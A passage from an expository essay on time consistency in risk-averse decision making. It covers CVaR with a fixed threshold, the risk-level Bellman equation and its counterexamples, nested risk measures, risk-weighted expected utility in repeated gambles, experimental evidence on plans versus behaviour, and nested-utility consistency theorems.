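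In the same tree with slightly different numbers and a level of 50%, heads still pays 10, and after tails the person chooses between 4 for sure and an even chance of 1 or 8. Before the toss, the worst half of the outcomes is the whole tails branch under either plan. It averages 4 with the sure amount and 4.5 with the gamble, so she plans to gamble. After tails, the worst half of the gamble is the outcome of 1, which is less than 4, so she takes the sure amount.

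At the start, the worst half of her prospects was everything that could follow tails. She averaged over that whole half, so she had no reason to be cautious about the second toss. After tails, she applies the 50% cutoff again and averages over only the worst half of the outcomes that remain.

*Time Consistency and Risk Averse Dynamic Decision Models* (Rudloff, Street and Valladão, 2014) shows how time inconsistency can affect an investor who maximizes half her expected final wealth plus half its CVaR at the 5% level. She has 1 unit to invest over two periods. A safe asset earns nothing, and in each period a stock either doubles or loses half its value, with equal probability. Her best plan is to start with half her wealth in the stock. If the stock rises, she will have 1.5 and put everything in the stock; if it falls, she will have 0.75 and put everything in the safe asset. This plan guarantees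 her at least 0.75, and the gamble after a rise does not lower that minimum. But once the stock has risen, she applies the same objective to the remaining period alone and moves everything to the safe asset.

The plan scores 1.031 at the start, but her actual behavior scores 0.938, less than the 1 she would have had by never holding the stock. She took the first risk because she planned to take a second, which she then declined.

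### Carrying a threshold

Like the mean-variance score, CVaR is the best value of an ordinary expectation over a number η:

CVaR(X) = max over η of η − (1/α) · E[max(η − X, 0)].

The expectation is the average shortfall below the threshold η. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz treat both scores as optimized certainty equivalents, a family in which η is the amount a person takes now against an uncertain income. For the mean-variance score, this requires the limit on high outcomes given above. She can therefore use the same remedy for both scores, choosing η at the start and keeping it fixed.

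Bäuerle and Ott developed this method for CVaR in 2011. For a given η, the person minimises the expected shortfall in the same way as she maximised a curved function of lifetime utility. She adds her accumulated reward, z, to the state, and the value after the last date is the shortfall, max(η − z, 0). She solves this problem for each η and keeps the η that gives the CVaR objective its highest value. In the tree, she has no reward before she chooses, so z is 0 at that point.

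| Threshold η | Expected shortfall after tails, sure amount | Expected shortfall after tails, gamble | Best value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 8 | 4 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 6 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 12 | 8 | 7.5 | 2.5 |

Every threshold from 8 to 10 is optimal, and she gambles under each of them. If she had already received 3 units and the threshold were 11, her problem after tails would be the same as in the row for 8, because only the gap η − z matters.

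The threshold sums up everything she needs to know about the branches that did not occur. Although CVaR itself ignores past reward, she has to remember it because the threshold applies to the final total, and she needs to know how much of that total she already has. She still has much less to remember than under the date-by-date rule, which needed a separate number for each remaining date. Distributional dynamic programming combines the threshold and past reward in its stock.

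Two complaints remain. The first is that a continuous extra variable again adds computation, and here, as Godbout and Durand point out, the variable has no fixed upper limit. Rudloff and colleagues record the second, that the person's later objective makes no economic sense. After tails, her only reason to care about falling short of 8, a number she chose with the prospect of 10 in mind, may be that it was part of the plan. This complaint is much weaker if the threshold stands for something, such as a debt due at the end.

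### Tracking a risk level instead

A second way of writing CVaR seemed to offer an extra variable that needed less computation. In this version, an opponent may change the probabilities of the outcomes, provided that none grows by more than a factor of 1/α, and CVaR is the lowest average the opponent can bring about. At the 50% level, each probability can at most double. In the tree with 10 after heads, the opponent makes tails certain. This uses the whole allowance, so the probabilities after tails stay as they are, and the person's level there rises from 50% to 100%, which means she should care about the plain average.

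Chow and co-authors stated the general rule in 2015. If the current level is y and the opponent multiplies the probability p(s′) of the next state by ξ(s′), the level there becomes yξ(s′), and

CVaR at y = min over ξ of Σ p(s′) · ξ(s′) · (CVaR at yξ(s′), from s′ on).

The factors ξ must lie between 0 and 1/y and average 1. The rule is correct for a fixed plan. The level y always lies between 0 and 1, so a modest number of grid points can cover its range. Chow and co-authors turned the rule into a Bellman equation by letting the person take the best action for each state and level, and many later methods built on theirs. In 2023, Hau and co-authors published counterexamples in which the equation returns a suboptimal policy.

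Changing the heads payoff from 10 to 6, with the level still at 50%, is enough to produce the error. If the person takes the 4 after tails, the worst half of the outcomes averages 4. If she gambles, the worst half consists of the 1 and half of the 6s, and averages 3.5. The highest worst-half average she can get is therefore 4.

Solving the equation backward gives 4.25. After tails, the sure amount is better at levels up to 87.5% and the gamble is better above that. The opponent chooses a level y for tails, which leaves 1 − y for heads. Below 87.5%, the value is 6(1 − y) + 4y, which falls as y rises. Above 87.5%, the person gambles and the value rises again. The minimum is at 87.5%, where the value is 0.75 + 3.5 = 4.25. If she had been offered a sure 4.1 at the outset, following the equation would have meant rejecting it for a tree worth at most 4.

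The equation is wrong because it makes the opponent set a level before she chooses, which lets her pick the better action for that level. CVaR applies to a whole plan, so the opponent should already know what she will do after tails. If she will take the sure amount, the opponent raises the level there to 100%. If she will gamble, the opponent leaves it at 50% and puts all the weight after tails on the outcome of 1. A level of 87.5% is not the opponent's best choice against either action.

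Godbout and Durand trace the counterexamples to this kind of mismatch. They prove that the equation never undervalues a policy that depends on the level, and that it overvalues one when no single assignment of levels satisfies all the requirements at once. They also prove that in some problems no single policy based on state and level is best for every starting level, a limit that a better algorithm cannot remove.

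The tree with 6 is such a problem. With a starting level of 50%, the person should take the sure amount. With a starting level of 90%, she should gamble, since the gamble is worth 4.94 and the sure amount 4.89. We can consider any rule that bases the choice after tails on the level at that point.

1. From a 50% start, a level y at which the rule takes the sure amount is worth 6 − 2y. If y is below 80%, this is more than 4.4.
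2. The opponent can always choose 80% instead, which is worth 4.4 if the rule takes the sure amount there and 4.1 if it gambles. So if the rule is to end with the sure amount, as it should, the opponent must settle on a level of at least 80%.
3. From a 90% start, the opponent can choose any level from 80% to 100% after tails and ranks those levels in the same order as before. The opponent settles on the same level, and the rule takes the sure amount again, which is now wrong.

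Godbout and Durand therefore recommend training a separate policy for each risk level of interest, rather than one policy for all levels. The threshold method also produces a separate policy for each level.

### Applying the measure at every stage

One can also give up the total and build consistency in from the start. A nested risk measure scores the last stage, treats that score as if it were money, and applies the same measure again one stage earlier:

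Vₜ = ρ(r + Vₜ₊₁),

where ρ may be CVaR or another measure of the same general kind. Bäuerle and Glauner (2020), in *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures*, prove, under some continuity conditions, that a Bellman equation then holds and that the best policy needs only the current state. They assume that ρ never falls when every outcome improves and that a sure extra amount raises it by that amount. Backward induction then works for the same reason as with recursive utility. The mean-variance score fails the first assumption, as the gamble on 0 or 22 showed.

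Under the nested score, the sure amount in the original CVaR tree is worth 4 after tails and the gamble is worth 1. At the start, the worse half of 10 and 4 is 4, and the worse half of 10 and 1 is 1, so the person prefers the sure amount at both dates. But the worst half of the final totals from the plan to gamble, which she now values at 1, averages 4.5. The nested score is consistent because it no longer measures that average.

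Nesting renews the opponent's allowance at each stage. The probability of ending with 1 is ¼, and an opponent who can double probabilities at each of two tosses can raise it to 1. Under CVaR of the total, the opponent could raise it only to ½. Bäuerle and Glauner establish the general connection between nested measures and an opponent who picks new probabilities at every stage. The effect of this caution grows with the number of stages. With ten fair tosses and a 50% level, the nested score of a fixed plan is its result on one path out of 1,024.

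The score from a nested measure also depends on when the person gets her information, as recursive utility does. If somebody tossed both coins at the start, the plan to gamble would have the same final outcomes with the same probabilities, but its nested score would be 4.5. Exponential utility without discounting does not depend on timing in this way, because its certainty equivalent is the same whether one computes it at once or stage by stage.

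Rudloff and colleagues favour nesting because it takes risk into account in every state, whereas their investor's first plan ignored risk after a good year. They show that the nested value is itself a certainty equivalent, calculated stage by stage. Using it, their investor never buys the stock, which is more cautious than the original plan. A sophisticated investor who kept the original score would not buy any stock either. She would foresee holding only the safe asset in the second period, so a first-period holding of x would score 1 − x/8. By the original score, both investors get 1, which is better than the naive investor's 0.938 but slightly below the 1.031 achievable with commitment.

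## Risk-weighted utility and repeated gambles

CVaR puts all the weight on the worst outcomes. Rank-dependent utility is a milder rule of the same kind. It counts every outcome, but weights each one by both its probability and its rank among the possible outcomes. Gilboa's rule for variation over time similarly made a date's weight depend on its rank. Quiggin proposed rank-dependent utility in 1982 for gambles with known probabilities. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak describes her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, as an extension of Quiggin's rule to a person's own degrees of belief. She defends it as an account of how a rational person may choose.

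Let the possible outcomes, from worst to best, be x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, and let pⱼ be the chance of getting xⱼ or better. The value of the gamble is

u(x₁) + r(p₂)(u(x₂) − u(x₁)) + … + r(pₙ)(u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)).

The person starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the chance of doing at least so well. If r(p) = p, this is expected utility. In Buchak's usual example r(p) = p², so an even chance of an improvement counts for only a quarter of it. Such a person is cautious even if her utility is linear in money. (CVaR fits the formula too, with an r that stays at zero until p reaches 1 − α and then rises in a straight line to 1.)

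### Three gambles

In 1963 Paul Samuelson described a colleague who refused an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100 but said he would accept a hundred such bets. Together, the hundred bets have an average return of $5,000 and about a 0.04% chance of a loss. Samuelson proved that someone who maximises expected utility cannot have both preferences if she would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth she might reach during the series. Thoma (2019), in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, shows that refusing the bet at all these levels would require an extreme utility function. A dollar added at $2,000 above her present wealth could add at most 0.2% as much utility as a dollar added at $100 below it, so the large possible gains in the series would hardly attract her.

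Risk-weighted utility allows both preferences. Let r(p) = p² and let utility equal money.

| Gambles taken | Possible totals, with their chances | Average total | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 (½), 200 (½) | 50 | −25 |
| 2 | −200 (¼), 100 (½), 400 (¼) | 100 | −12.5 |
| 3 | −300 (⅛), 0 (⅜), 300 (⅜), 600 (⅛) | 150 | 9.4 |

The last value is −300 + 300 × (⅞)² + 300 × (½)² + 300 × (⅛)². With a hundred gambles, the value is 4,004.56.

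Now suppose she receives the three offers one at a time and learns each result before the next offer. At the start she would like to accept all three, but when the third offer comes, that gamble is worth −25 to her, so she refuses it. Her earlier winnings or losses make no difference, because with linear utility they add the same amount to both options. If she is sophisticated, she knows at the second offer that she will refuse the third, so she again faces a single gamble worth −25 and refuses it. The same holds for the first offer. She therefore takes none of the gambles and ends up with 0, although at the start she would have paid up to 9.4 to bind herself to taking all three.

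A naive person does worse. She accepts the first gamble because she expects to accept the other two. After the result, two gambles remain, and together they are worth −12.5, so she stops. She has taken exactly one gamble, which she valued at −25. (When she learns the results as she goes, her best plan at the start is in fact slightly different: to keep gambling until she is ahead and then stop, which is worth 10.9. It fails for the same reason, since after a first loss she will not go on.)

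She changes her mind because the weights change. At the start, planning to take the third gamble after two losses replaces a ¼ chance of −200 with a ⅛ chance of −300 and a ⅛ chance of 0. These two results take the lowest places in the ranking, with weights of 1 − (⅞)² = 15/64 and (⅞)² − (¾)² = 13/64. The possible loss subtracts 23.4 and the possible gain adds 40.6, so she wants to gamble. Once she has lost twice, only these two results remain possible. The loss now has a weight of ¾ and subtracts 75, while the gain has a weight of ¼ and adds 50, so she declines. The two weights were closer together at the start because other results were still possible. Her preference therefore depends on branches that chance did not take, which violates history independence, as with variance and CVaR.

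If she doesn't learn the results until the end, she accepts all three gambles instead. Stefánsson (2020), in *The Tragedy of the Risk Averse*, treats her choice as one between smaller and larger bundles of gambles. Once she has accepted two, she accepts the third because she values a bundle of three at 9.4 and a bundle of two at −12.5. Working backward, she accepts the first two as well. Thoma writes that a sophisticated person would refuse every gamble even in this case, but that is true only if she ignores the unresolved risks she has already accepted.

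### Does consistency require expected utility?

The best-known violation of expected utility is the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a sure $1 million to an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Risk-weighted utility can represent these choices. If the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 1 and 2, and r(p) = p² as before, the sure $1 million is worth 1 and its alternative 0.990, while the 10% chance of $5 million is worth 0.020 and its alternative 0.012.

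Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, credits Raiffa (1968) with splitting each problem into two stages. A draw from a hundred tickets first shows whether the number is between 1 and 89. If it is, the person receives $1 million in the first problem and nothing in the second. Otherwise, she chooses between a sure $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Because this choice is the same in both problems, someone who looks only forward must make it the same way each time. With the weights above, the 10/11 chance is worth 1.65, so she gambles both times, although she had planned to take the sure million in the first problem. Someone with the same plans who preferred the sure million at that point would instead break her plan in the second problem.

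Hammond generalised the argument in 1988. He required a rational person to look only forward and, whatever order she learns things in, to end up with the plan she would have chosen if she had settled everything at the start. Given some technical assumptions, only people who maximise expected utility can always meet both requirements. Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, gives a version with clearer assumptions. Suppose a person's preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, she looks only forward, and she reduces a multi-stage gamble to a single stage by multiplying the probabilities. Then she is dynamically consistent if and only if her preferences satisfy independence, and so fit expected utility.

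Etchart-Vincent argues that this theorem does not by itself show that violating independence is irrational, because one can keep consistency and drop one of the other assumptions. Recursive utility, for example, drops reduction. If the person with three gambles applied her rule stage by stage, as recursive utility does, each gamble would lower the value of the series by 25, so all three would be worth −75 and a hundred would be worth −2,500. She would refuse them from the start and never change her mind. But she would also no longer be willing to accept a long series, and that willingness was a reason for adopting the theory.

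Machina gave up forward-looking evaluation instead. In his view, a risk a person has borne is gone "in the sense of having been consumed", but it can still affect what she wants. After two losses she would still count the results she might have had, value the third gamble at 17.2 and accept it, so she would need no self-control to carry out the plan.

A case about fairness most easily shows why results that did not occur might matter. Bradley and Stefánsson's *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* discusses a person who has one good to give to Robbie or Bobbie and prefers tossing a coin to giving it to either of them outright. Suppose Bobbie wins the toss. If she now looks only forward, she faces the original choice again and should keep tossing. But she has a good reason to stop, because Robbie has had his chance. Bradley and Stefánsson argue that people may value chances in themselves,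 and that this can justify giving up both forward-looking evaluation and reduction in the right circumstances. Machina's reply depends on a gambler caring in the same way about money she would have won after a different toss, and it is less obvious that she should.

McClennen instead defends resolute choice as rational. The person with three gambles accepts the third because she planned to, even though by then she would rather decline it. Lotito applies the idea to Hammond's example of a potential addict, who would most like to try a drug and then stop. A naive person becomes addicted, and a sophisticated one never starts. A resolute person tries the drug and stops as planned. McClennen has to assume that she can follow such a plan, but an addict may be unable to, however firmly she made it. Critics also object that even if she can follow it, choosing against her present preference is irrational.

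*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability*, also by Thoma (2018), asks why anyone should accept both of Hammond's requirements. Instrumental rationality means taking good means to one's ends, so one must first know what those ends are. If they are the gambles still open to a person, she has reason to follow her present preferences but no reason to regret departing from an earlier plan. If they include the gambles she faced at the start, she has reason to keep to the plan but not to follow preferences that ignore it. Thoma concludes that neither view of her ends supports both requirements. A defender of expected utility could reply that her ends might include both, but that would give her reason to compromise between them, and it would not follow that she must change her preferences until the conflict disappears.

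### Is the better plan available?

A more practical objection is that a person who violates expected utility may turn down something she could have had for free. Briggs raises this objection against Buchak using the first Allais problem. Suppose someone offers to tell the person, before she chooses, whether the ticket is between 1 and 89, and to pay her a bonus worth 0.005 in utility for listening. If she is sophisticated, she knows that she will gamble if she learns it is not. Accepting the offer is therefore worth 0.990 + 0.005 = 0.995 to her, so she prefers to refuse it and take the sure million, worth 1. Yet by accepting the offer and still taking the million, she would have had both the million and the bonus, worth 1.005.

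Buchak agrees that it is irrational to choose a plan when another available plan is better whatever happens, but she denies that the better plan was available in this case. A sophisticated person predicts her later choices much as she would predict another person's, and she can never choose "listen, then take the million" as a whole. Briggs replies that being able to perform each step when its time comes is enough to make the plan available.

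According to Buchak, the answer depends on what an agent is. One view takes a person to be a series of temporary selves, each making its own choice. The earlier and later selves are then like two players in a game who reach a result that is worse for both, even though each did her best given what the other would do. Another view takes the agent to be the person who lasts through time. Such a person can choose the whole plan, so she has no reason to treat her later choices as fixed and can be resolute. Buchak thinks that Briggs takes sophisticated choice from the first view and the availability of the better plan from the second. The objection therefore needs a view of agency that allows both. Buchak admits that her own position has a drawback too, since she cannot accept sophisticated choice and also hold that standards of rationality apply to a person over time.

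Briggs also objects that risk-weighted utility makes decisions hard to simplify, because the value of one part of a gamble can depend on all the others. Buchak answers that each branch's contribution can be calculated separately when every outcome on one branch is at least as good as every outcome on the other, as long as the probabilities of the branches stay the same. In an example from Briggs, a frozen yogurt may be cursed and may come with a topping. Every cursed outcome is worse than every uncursed one, so the buyer can consider the two groups separately. She cannot separate the outcomes with a topping from those without one in the same way.

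This helps someone who is making a plan, but it does not make her keep to it. After two losses, the third gamble leaves her with a total of −300 or 0, while every other branch of the series ends at 0 or better. The third gamble's contribution to the plan can therefore be calculated separately, and it is positive. She still refuses the gamble when she reaches it, because she then gives −300 a weight of ¾ and 0 a weight of ¼.

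### A lifetime of gambles

Samuelson's colleague presumably faced other risks after refusing the $200 bet. Thoma argues that once a person takes such future risks into account, risk-weighted utility stops being a real alternative to expected utility. Suppose someone chooses each day between cycling to work, which is reliable, and taking a train that may be early or late, with the same chances and utilities as the bet. She cycles on both days if she plans two days at a time, but takes the train every day if she plans three at a time. Adding an unrelated risky lunch to each of two days also changes her decision about the train.

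Thoma's argument runs as follows.

1. A rational person tries to choose as she would if she considered all the decisions of her life together.
2. If she is resolute, she picks the best plan for the whole of that problem and follows it.
3. As the number of repetitions of a gamble grows, its risk-weighted value per repetition approaches its expected utility, a result Buchak proved.
4. A resolute person who faces many small risks will therefore treat each of them almost as an expected-utility maximiser would.

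A hundred repetitions of the $200 bet bring the value per gamble to 40, compared with an average of 50. Samuelson's colleague should therefore accept the single bet, and the theory fails to justify the caution it was designed to explain. Thoma considers letting people frame their decisions as they like, or be resolute only when they want to be, but then the same function r is compatible with accepting every gamble or refusing every gamble, and it no longer describes a stable attitude to risk.

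The first two steps are open to dispute. The last step goes beyond Buchak's theorem, because real risks are not copies of one another, and Thoma only speculates that the result extends to a varied mix. The conclusion also concerns small, largely independent risks. Decisions as large as buying a house or changing careers are too rare in a person's life to average out in this way.

Stefánsson accepts the first step and rejects the second. A person can decide only about the gamble in front of her now, however far ahead she looks. She may intend to accept the later ones and still refuse them when they come. Her problem is therefore a game between successive selves, which Stefánsson solves by the same backward induction as above. The last self is in a Prisoner's Dilemma, since the others would like her to accept but she prefers to refuse no matter what they have done. The first self, by contrast,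 would accept if she could rely on the other two to do the same, because accepting would then be worth 9.4 and refusing −12.5. She refuses only because she cannot rely on them. Stefánsson compares the result to the tragedy of the commons and concludes, against Thoma, that taking the long view makes no difference to what such a person does.

He also challenges defenders of resolute choice to explain why it should not apply between people. One self cannot choose for another, just as one player in a Prisoner's Dilemma cannot choose for the other, so if resoluteness is rational within a person, it should also be rational between players. McClennen and Gauthier accept something like this, but most people who favour resolute choice for individuals probably would not. Someone who thinks a person is more than a series of selves will not accept the comparison.

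The induction also works only if the person knows which gamble is the last. Thoma points out that people rarely know this, and argues that a sophisticated person who expects many more offers will accept. However, refusing every gamble is still an equilibrium when the game has no known end. If she expects her later selves to refuse, she again faces a single gamble worth −25. She will therefore accept only if she expects a long series and has some confidence that her later selves will accept too, and the theory does not explain where that confidence comes from.

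### What people plan and what they do

Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, compared people's plans with their later behaviour, first among customers of an online brokerage. The data cover 187,521 traders and 15.6 million positions, mostly in currencies, between June 2013 and August 2015. The brokerage required traders to set a loss and a gain at which each position would close automatically. Traders could later change these limits or close the position themselves.

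Traders initially tended to plan on taking small losses and waiting for larger gains. 46% of traders most often set the loss limit closer to the purchase price than the gain limit, while 32% usually did the opposite. But after a loss, traders most often moved the loss limit further away, and after a gain, they most often sold before reaching the gain limit. Adjusted for borrowed money, the median position's gain limit was 3.94 percentage points larger than its loss limit at the start, but its loss limit was 5.46 points larger than its gain limit by closing.

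The tilt in the original plans was modest, with the closer limit on losses in 39% of positions and on gains in 34%. Traders also knew that they could revise the limits, so some may not have thought of them as plans, and others may have changed their beliefs about prices. The experiments avoid these problems. In the main one, 295 people recruited online could bet 50 cents on a fair coin, either doubling the money or losing it. One group could bet once. A second could bet up to 26 times, seeing each result and stopping whenever they liked. A third faced the same series but first set binding limits on gains and losses.

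| | Free to stop at any time | Binding limits |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 99 | 99 |
| Started betting | 81 (82%) | 94 (95%) |
| Continuing past the third bet, after a first win compared with a first loss | 27 points less likely | 12 points more likely |

Of those with binding limits who started, 84% had chosen a lower limit for losses than for gains, with averages of $4.20 for losses and $7.99 for gains. The people who were free to stop did the opposite, stopping sooner after a win than after a loss. Chance decided who won the first bet, so this difference cannot be due to winners and losers being different kinds of people. However, the comparison is between groups, so it does not show how many individuals would have broken their plans. A further experiment with 149 people helps with this because some of them could override their limits. Of those who could and who reached a limit,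 80.7% took more risk.

People seem somewhat aware of the problem, because more of them started when their limits were binding. Their foresight is incomplete, though, since limits they could override encouraged just as many to start.

These results are evidence for dynamic inconsistency but not for the squared-chance rule. A person with that rule and linear utility values any plan made up of fair bets at zero or less, so she would not start betting. Suppose she could bet G twice and planned to stop after a loss. She would have a ¼ chance of winning 2G, a ¼ chance of breaking even and a ½ chance of losing G, and would value the plan at −0.625G. To find such a plan attractive, she would have to give extra weight to the small chance of the large gain.

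Heimer and colleagues find that rank-dependent weights alone do not explain why people depart from their plans in opposite directions after gains and losses. Cumulative prospect theory, which adds a reference point to rank-dependent weighting, fits better. Under this theory, people are cautious about gains and willing to take risks to avoid losses. When they plan, they give extra weight to a large win because it is unlikely. After the first bet, the remaining chances are closer to even, and most of the extra weight disappears. They then stop after a win to protect it and continue after a loss to try to recover it. Barberis had derived this pattern from the theory in 2012.

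People are therefore attracted to the series for a different reason from Samuelson's colleague. Repeating his favourable bet makes a loss less likely. People start a series of fair bets, even though repetition does not improve the average, because they can arrange for small losses and a chance of a large gain. When Heimer and colleagues offered 148 other people single lotteries with the same spread of results as either the plans or the actual behaviour, 76% chose to gamble, and 77% of those chose the lottery that matched the plans.

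Laboratory tests have also looked more directly at the assumptions in Hammond's argument. Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998) used the common ratio effect, in which people who prefer a sure prize to a likely larger one change their preference when both chances shrink in the same proportion. As Heimer and colleagues summarise the results, the experiment separated four principles that together lead to expected utility: separability, frame independence, the reduction of compound lotteries and timing independence. Only timing independence failed, which suggests that people choose differently before and after an earlier risk has been resolved. Some violations of expected utility thus do go together with inconsistency. (The squared-chance rule doesn't produce this particular effect, because reducing both chances by the same factor also reduces both weights by the same factor.)

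The results of three other experiments are more consistent for behaviour than for plans. In Ploner's experiment and in Andrade and Iyer's, people planned to bet more after a gain than after a loss, but in Barkan and Busemeyer's they planned the reverse. In all three, people who had seen the result of a first gamble took more risk after a loss than after a gain.

A last experiment by Heimer and colleagues bears on whether people's welfare should be judged by their plans or by their later choices. They let 160 people make the first bet and then asked for the most they would be willing to lose and gain in total, counting what they had already won or lost. The options were the same as for people who simply chose whether to continue, but the answers resembled the original plans, with people willing to go on for longer after gains than after losses. Heimer and colleagues take this as support for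 using plans as the standard. By that standard, naive people in a simulation based on cumulative prospect theory lose the equivalent of up to twice the stake of a single bet. The evidence for the standard is suggestive at best, because asking for a maximum loss and a maximum gain is very close to asking for a plan, and the question may have led people back to the answers they would have given at the start. The paper was published in the *American Economic Review* in 2025, and the published abstract reports the same reversal between plans and behaviour.

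## What divides the consistent cases from the inconsistent ones

Whether a person keeps to her plan depends on how her later ranking relates to her earlier one. Two theorems give the exact relation, one for consumption without risk and one for consumption that depends on chance.

### Nested utilities

Suppose a person spends an income over three dates at given prices. At date 1 she ranks consumption streams by U₁(c₁, c₂, c₃). At date 2 she ranks the remaining consumption by U₂(c₂, c₃), which may also depend on c₁. *Consistent Intertemporal Decision Making* (Blackorby, Nissen and colleagues, 1973) proved that she follows her original plan at all prices and incomes if and only if, for every c₁, U₁ is an increasing function of U₂. Economists then call U₂ nested in U₁.

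One direction is immediate. Once c₁ is fixed, nested functions put the continuations in the same order, so the same continuation maximises both.

For the other direction, take any stream and set prices in proportion to the marginal utilities of U₁ at that stream. If her income is just enough to buy the stream and her indifference curves have the usual smooth, convex shape, the stream is her best plan. At date 2 she keeps to it only if U₂ gives the same rate of exchange between c₂ and c₃ at that stream as U₁ does. This is true for any stream, so the rates must agree everywhere, and the two functions have the same indifference curves over continuations.

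If she also ignores c₁ at date 2, then U₁ must have the form F(c₁, U₂(c₂, c₃)), with F increasing in U₂. This separates the future from the present, but c₂ and c₃ can still interact in any way inside U₂.

Johnsen and Donaldson (1985), in *The Structure of Intertemporal Preferences under Uncertainty and Time Consistent Plans*, extended the condition to risk. Let xₛ be the continuation in state s of date 2 and vₛ(xₛ) the utility by which the person will rank continuations there. She is consistent if and only if

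U₁ = F(c₁, v₁(x₁), v₂(x₂), …),

with F strictly increasing in every v. To see why consistency implies this form, take two plans with the same c₁ and the same v in each state. Change the first plan into the second one state at a time. Each change replaces a continuation with one that she will consider equally good in that state, so by consistency she is indifferent to it at date 1 too. The two plans are therefore equally good, and U₁ can depend only on c₁ and the v's.

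Expected utility is the case where F is linear in the v's. Cass (2008), in *Utility-Based Utility*, rejects the common belief that consistency requires something like it, and sees no good reason why a person should always trade utility in one state for utility in another at the same rate. The formula does not even need probabilities. For example, let

F = c₁ + ¾ × (the lower of v₁ and v₂) + ¼ × (the higher).

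This is the squared-chance rule for an even chance, applied one stage at a time. The weight on a state changes when it goes from being the worse state to the better one, which cannot happen under expected utility. But a higher v₁ raises F whatever v₂ is, so the person never has a reason to change her plan.

Johnsen and Donaldson allow each v to depend on past consumption, but Cass does not, because optimising would then come close to "choosing which habits to form".

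Cass also argues that consistency matters for the theory of markets. In Debreu's model, people buy all their future consumption in a single market at the start, specifying what they want in each event. Arrow showed that a sequence of ordinary markets can give the same result if there are enough financial assets. But a person who buys assets today to pay for next year's consumption must still want that consumption next year. Debreu wrote that his approach allows utility functions as general as those in a model without uncertainty. Cass considers this claim formally correct but misleading.

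### The past and the other branches

If the person looks only forward, her ranking of continuations after a coin lands tails can depend neither on c₁ nor on what she would have had after heads. Two tests show whether her date-1 ranking is compatible with this. The first changes c₁ and checks whether her order of the continuations after tails reverses. The second restores the original c₁, changes what she would receive after heads, and checks again for a reversal.

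A rule that applies a curve to lifetime utility fails only the test on c₁, as the example with 9 units showed. The mean-variance score fails only the test on heads, and some rules fail both tests. Without risk there are no other branches, so a rule can violate history independence only by depending on the past.

These failures call for different kinds of memory. The person can record her past consumption by date 2, so she can still solve the problems after heads and after tails separately, provided she solves each for every consumption history she might bring to it. But if her preferences after tails depend on what she would have consumed after heads, she cannot evaluate her options after tails without knowing what she would have chosen after heads, and the same is true in reverse. This dependence undermines dynamic programming more seriously, because dynamic programming saves work by solving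 branches separately.

For the mean-variance score and CVaR, the branches are connected only through the fixed number η. Rank-dependent utility generally has no such number, because the weight on one outcome depends on how likely she is to do better or worse on all the other branches.

A person can also pass both tests and still change her plan because she measures time from each new present. This happens if she discounts unevenly or applies an exponential curve to a discounted total.

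| Rule | What the date-1 ranking of continuations depends on | What to add to the state | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected discounted utility | Neither the past nor other branches | Nothing | Attitudes to risk and to substitution over time are linked |
| Penalty on changes | Consumption at the previous date | That amount | Past consumption affects later choices |
| Even spread over the whole sequence | Utility at each past date | All of these utilities | The state grows with every date |
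| Habits | Past consumption | The habit stock | The person must forecast her habits correctly |
| Curve on lifetime utility | Past utility | Its running total, and the date if she discounts | Past pleasures affect her attitude to new risks |
| Exponential utility of a total | Neither | The date, if she discounts | Past rewards can never affect her attitude to risk |
| Recursive utility | Neither | Nothing | She cares when she gets news, even if she cannot use it |
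| Nested risk measures | Neither | Nothing | Caution builds up with the number of stages |
| Certainty equivalents date by date | Consumption in other states | A number for each remaining date, and the probability of the present state | The numbers depend on her choices in the other states |
| Mean-variance score and CVaR | Outcomes on other branches | The gap between a number fixed at the start and the total so far | She must search for the number, and it may mean nothing to her later |
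| Rank-dependent utility | Outcomes on other branches | The distribution of those outcomes | Dynamic programming saves little work |

For recursive utility with an infinite horizon, *Dynamic Programming with Recursive Preferences* (2018) gives conditions under which the Bellman equation has exactly one solution and at least one optimal policy exists. The last row covers *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013), in which Jaffray accepts that someone whose choices depend on other branches of the decision tree must give up dynamic programming. He treats resolute choice as cooperation between a person's successive selves, and proposes procedures that avoid dominated strategies and are practical to compute.

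Huntley and Troffaes (2012), in *Identifying subtree perfectness in decision trees*, directly study dependence on other branches. They solve a whole decision tree and compare the solution within one part of it with the solution of that part alone. If the two always agree, the decision rule is "subtree perfect", which excludes reasoning about events that did not occur. The more formal *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence* (2011) includes the condition that if all the available plans agree whenever an event fails to happen, choosing among them is the same as choosing given that the event happens.

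Huntley and Troffaes find that almost no rule except expected utility is subtree perfect in every tree. This does not contradict Johnsen and Donaldson, because Huntley and Troffaes reduce each strategy to a single gamble before applying the rule, whereas the formula with weights of ¾ and ¼ works stage by stage.

### When a better continuation makes no difference

The function F had to be strictly increasing. If F is only nondecreasing, the Bellman equation can still work, but Bellman's principle can fail.

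Suppose a person values a consumption stream by its lowest level, so that U₁ is the smallest of c₁, c₂ and c₃. She consumes 3 at date 1 and can then have either 8 and 8 or 3 and 5. Both plans are worth 3, so both are optimal at date 1. At date 2, however, the first continuation is worth 8 and the second only 3. An optimal plan can therefore have a suboptimal continuation, because once she has consumed 3, any continuation that never falls below 3 gives the whole plan the same value.

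Bellman did not say exactly which objectives his principle covers. *Composition Principles for Synthesis of Optimal Multistage Processes* (Mitten, 1964) gave simple sufficient conditions for building the best process from the best parts. *Dynamic Programming on Recursive Reward Systems* (Furukawa and Iwamoto, 1976) separated two versions of the principle. Let g(a, v) be the value of taking action a now and then following a continuation worth v. Suppose an optimal plan takes a and follows a continuation worth v, while the best available continuation is worth v*.

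1. If g never falls as v rises, g(a, v*) is at least g(a, v).
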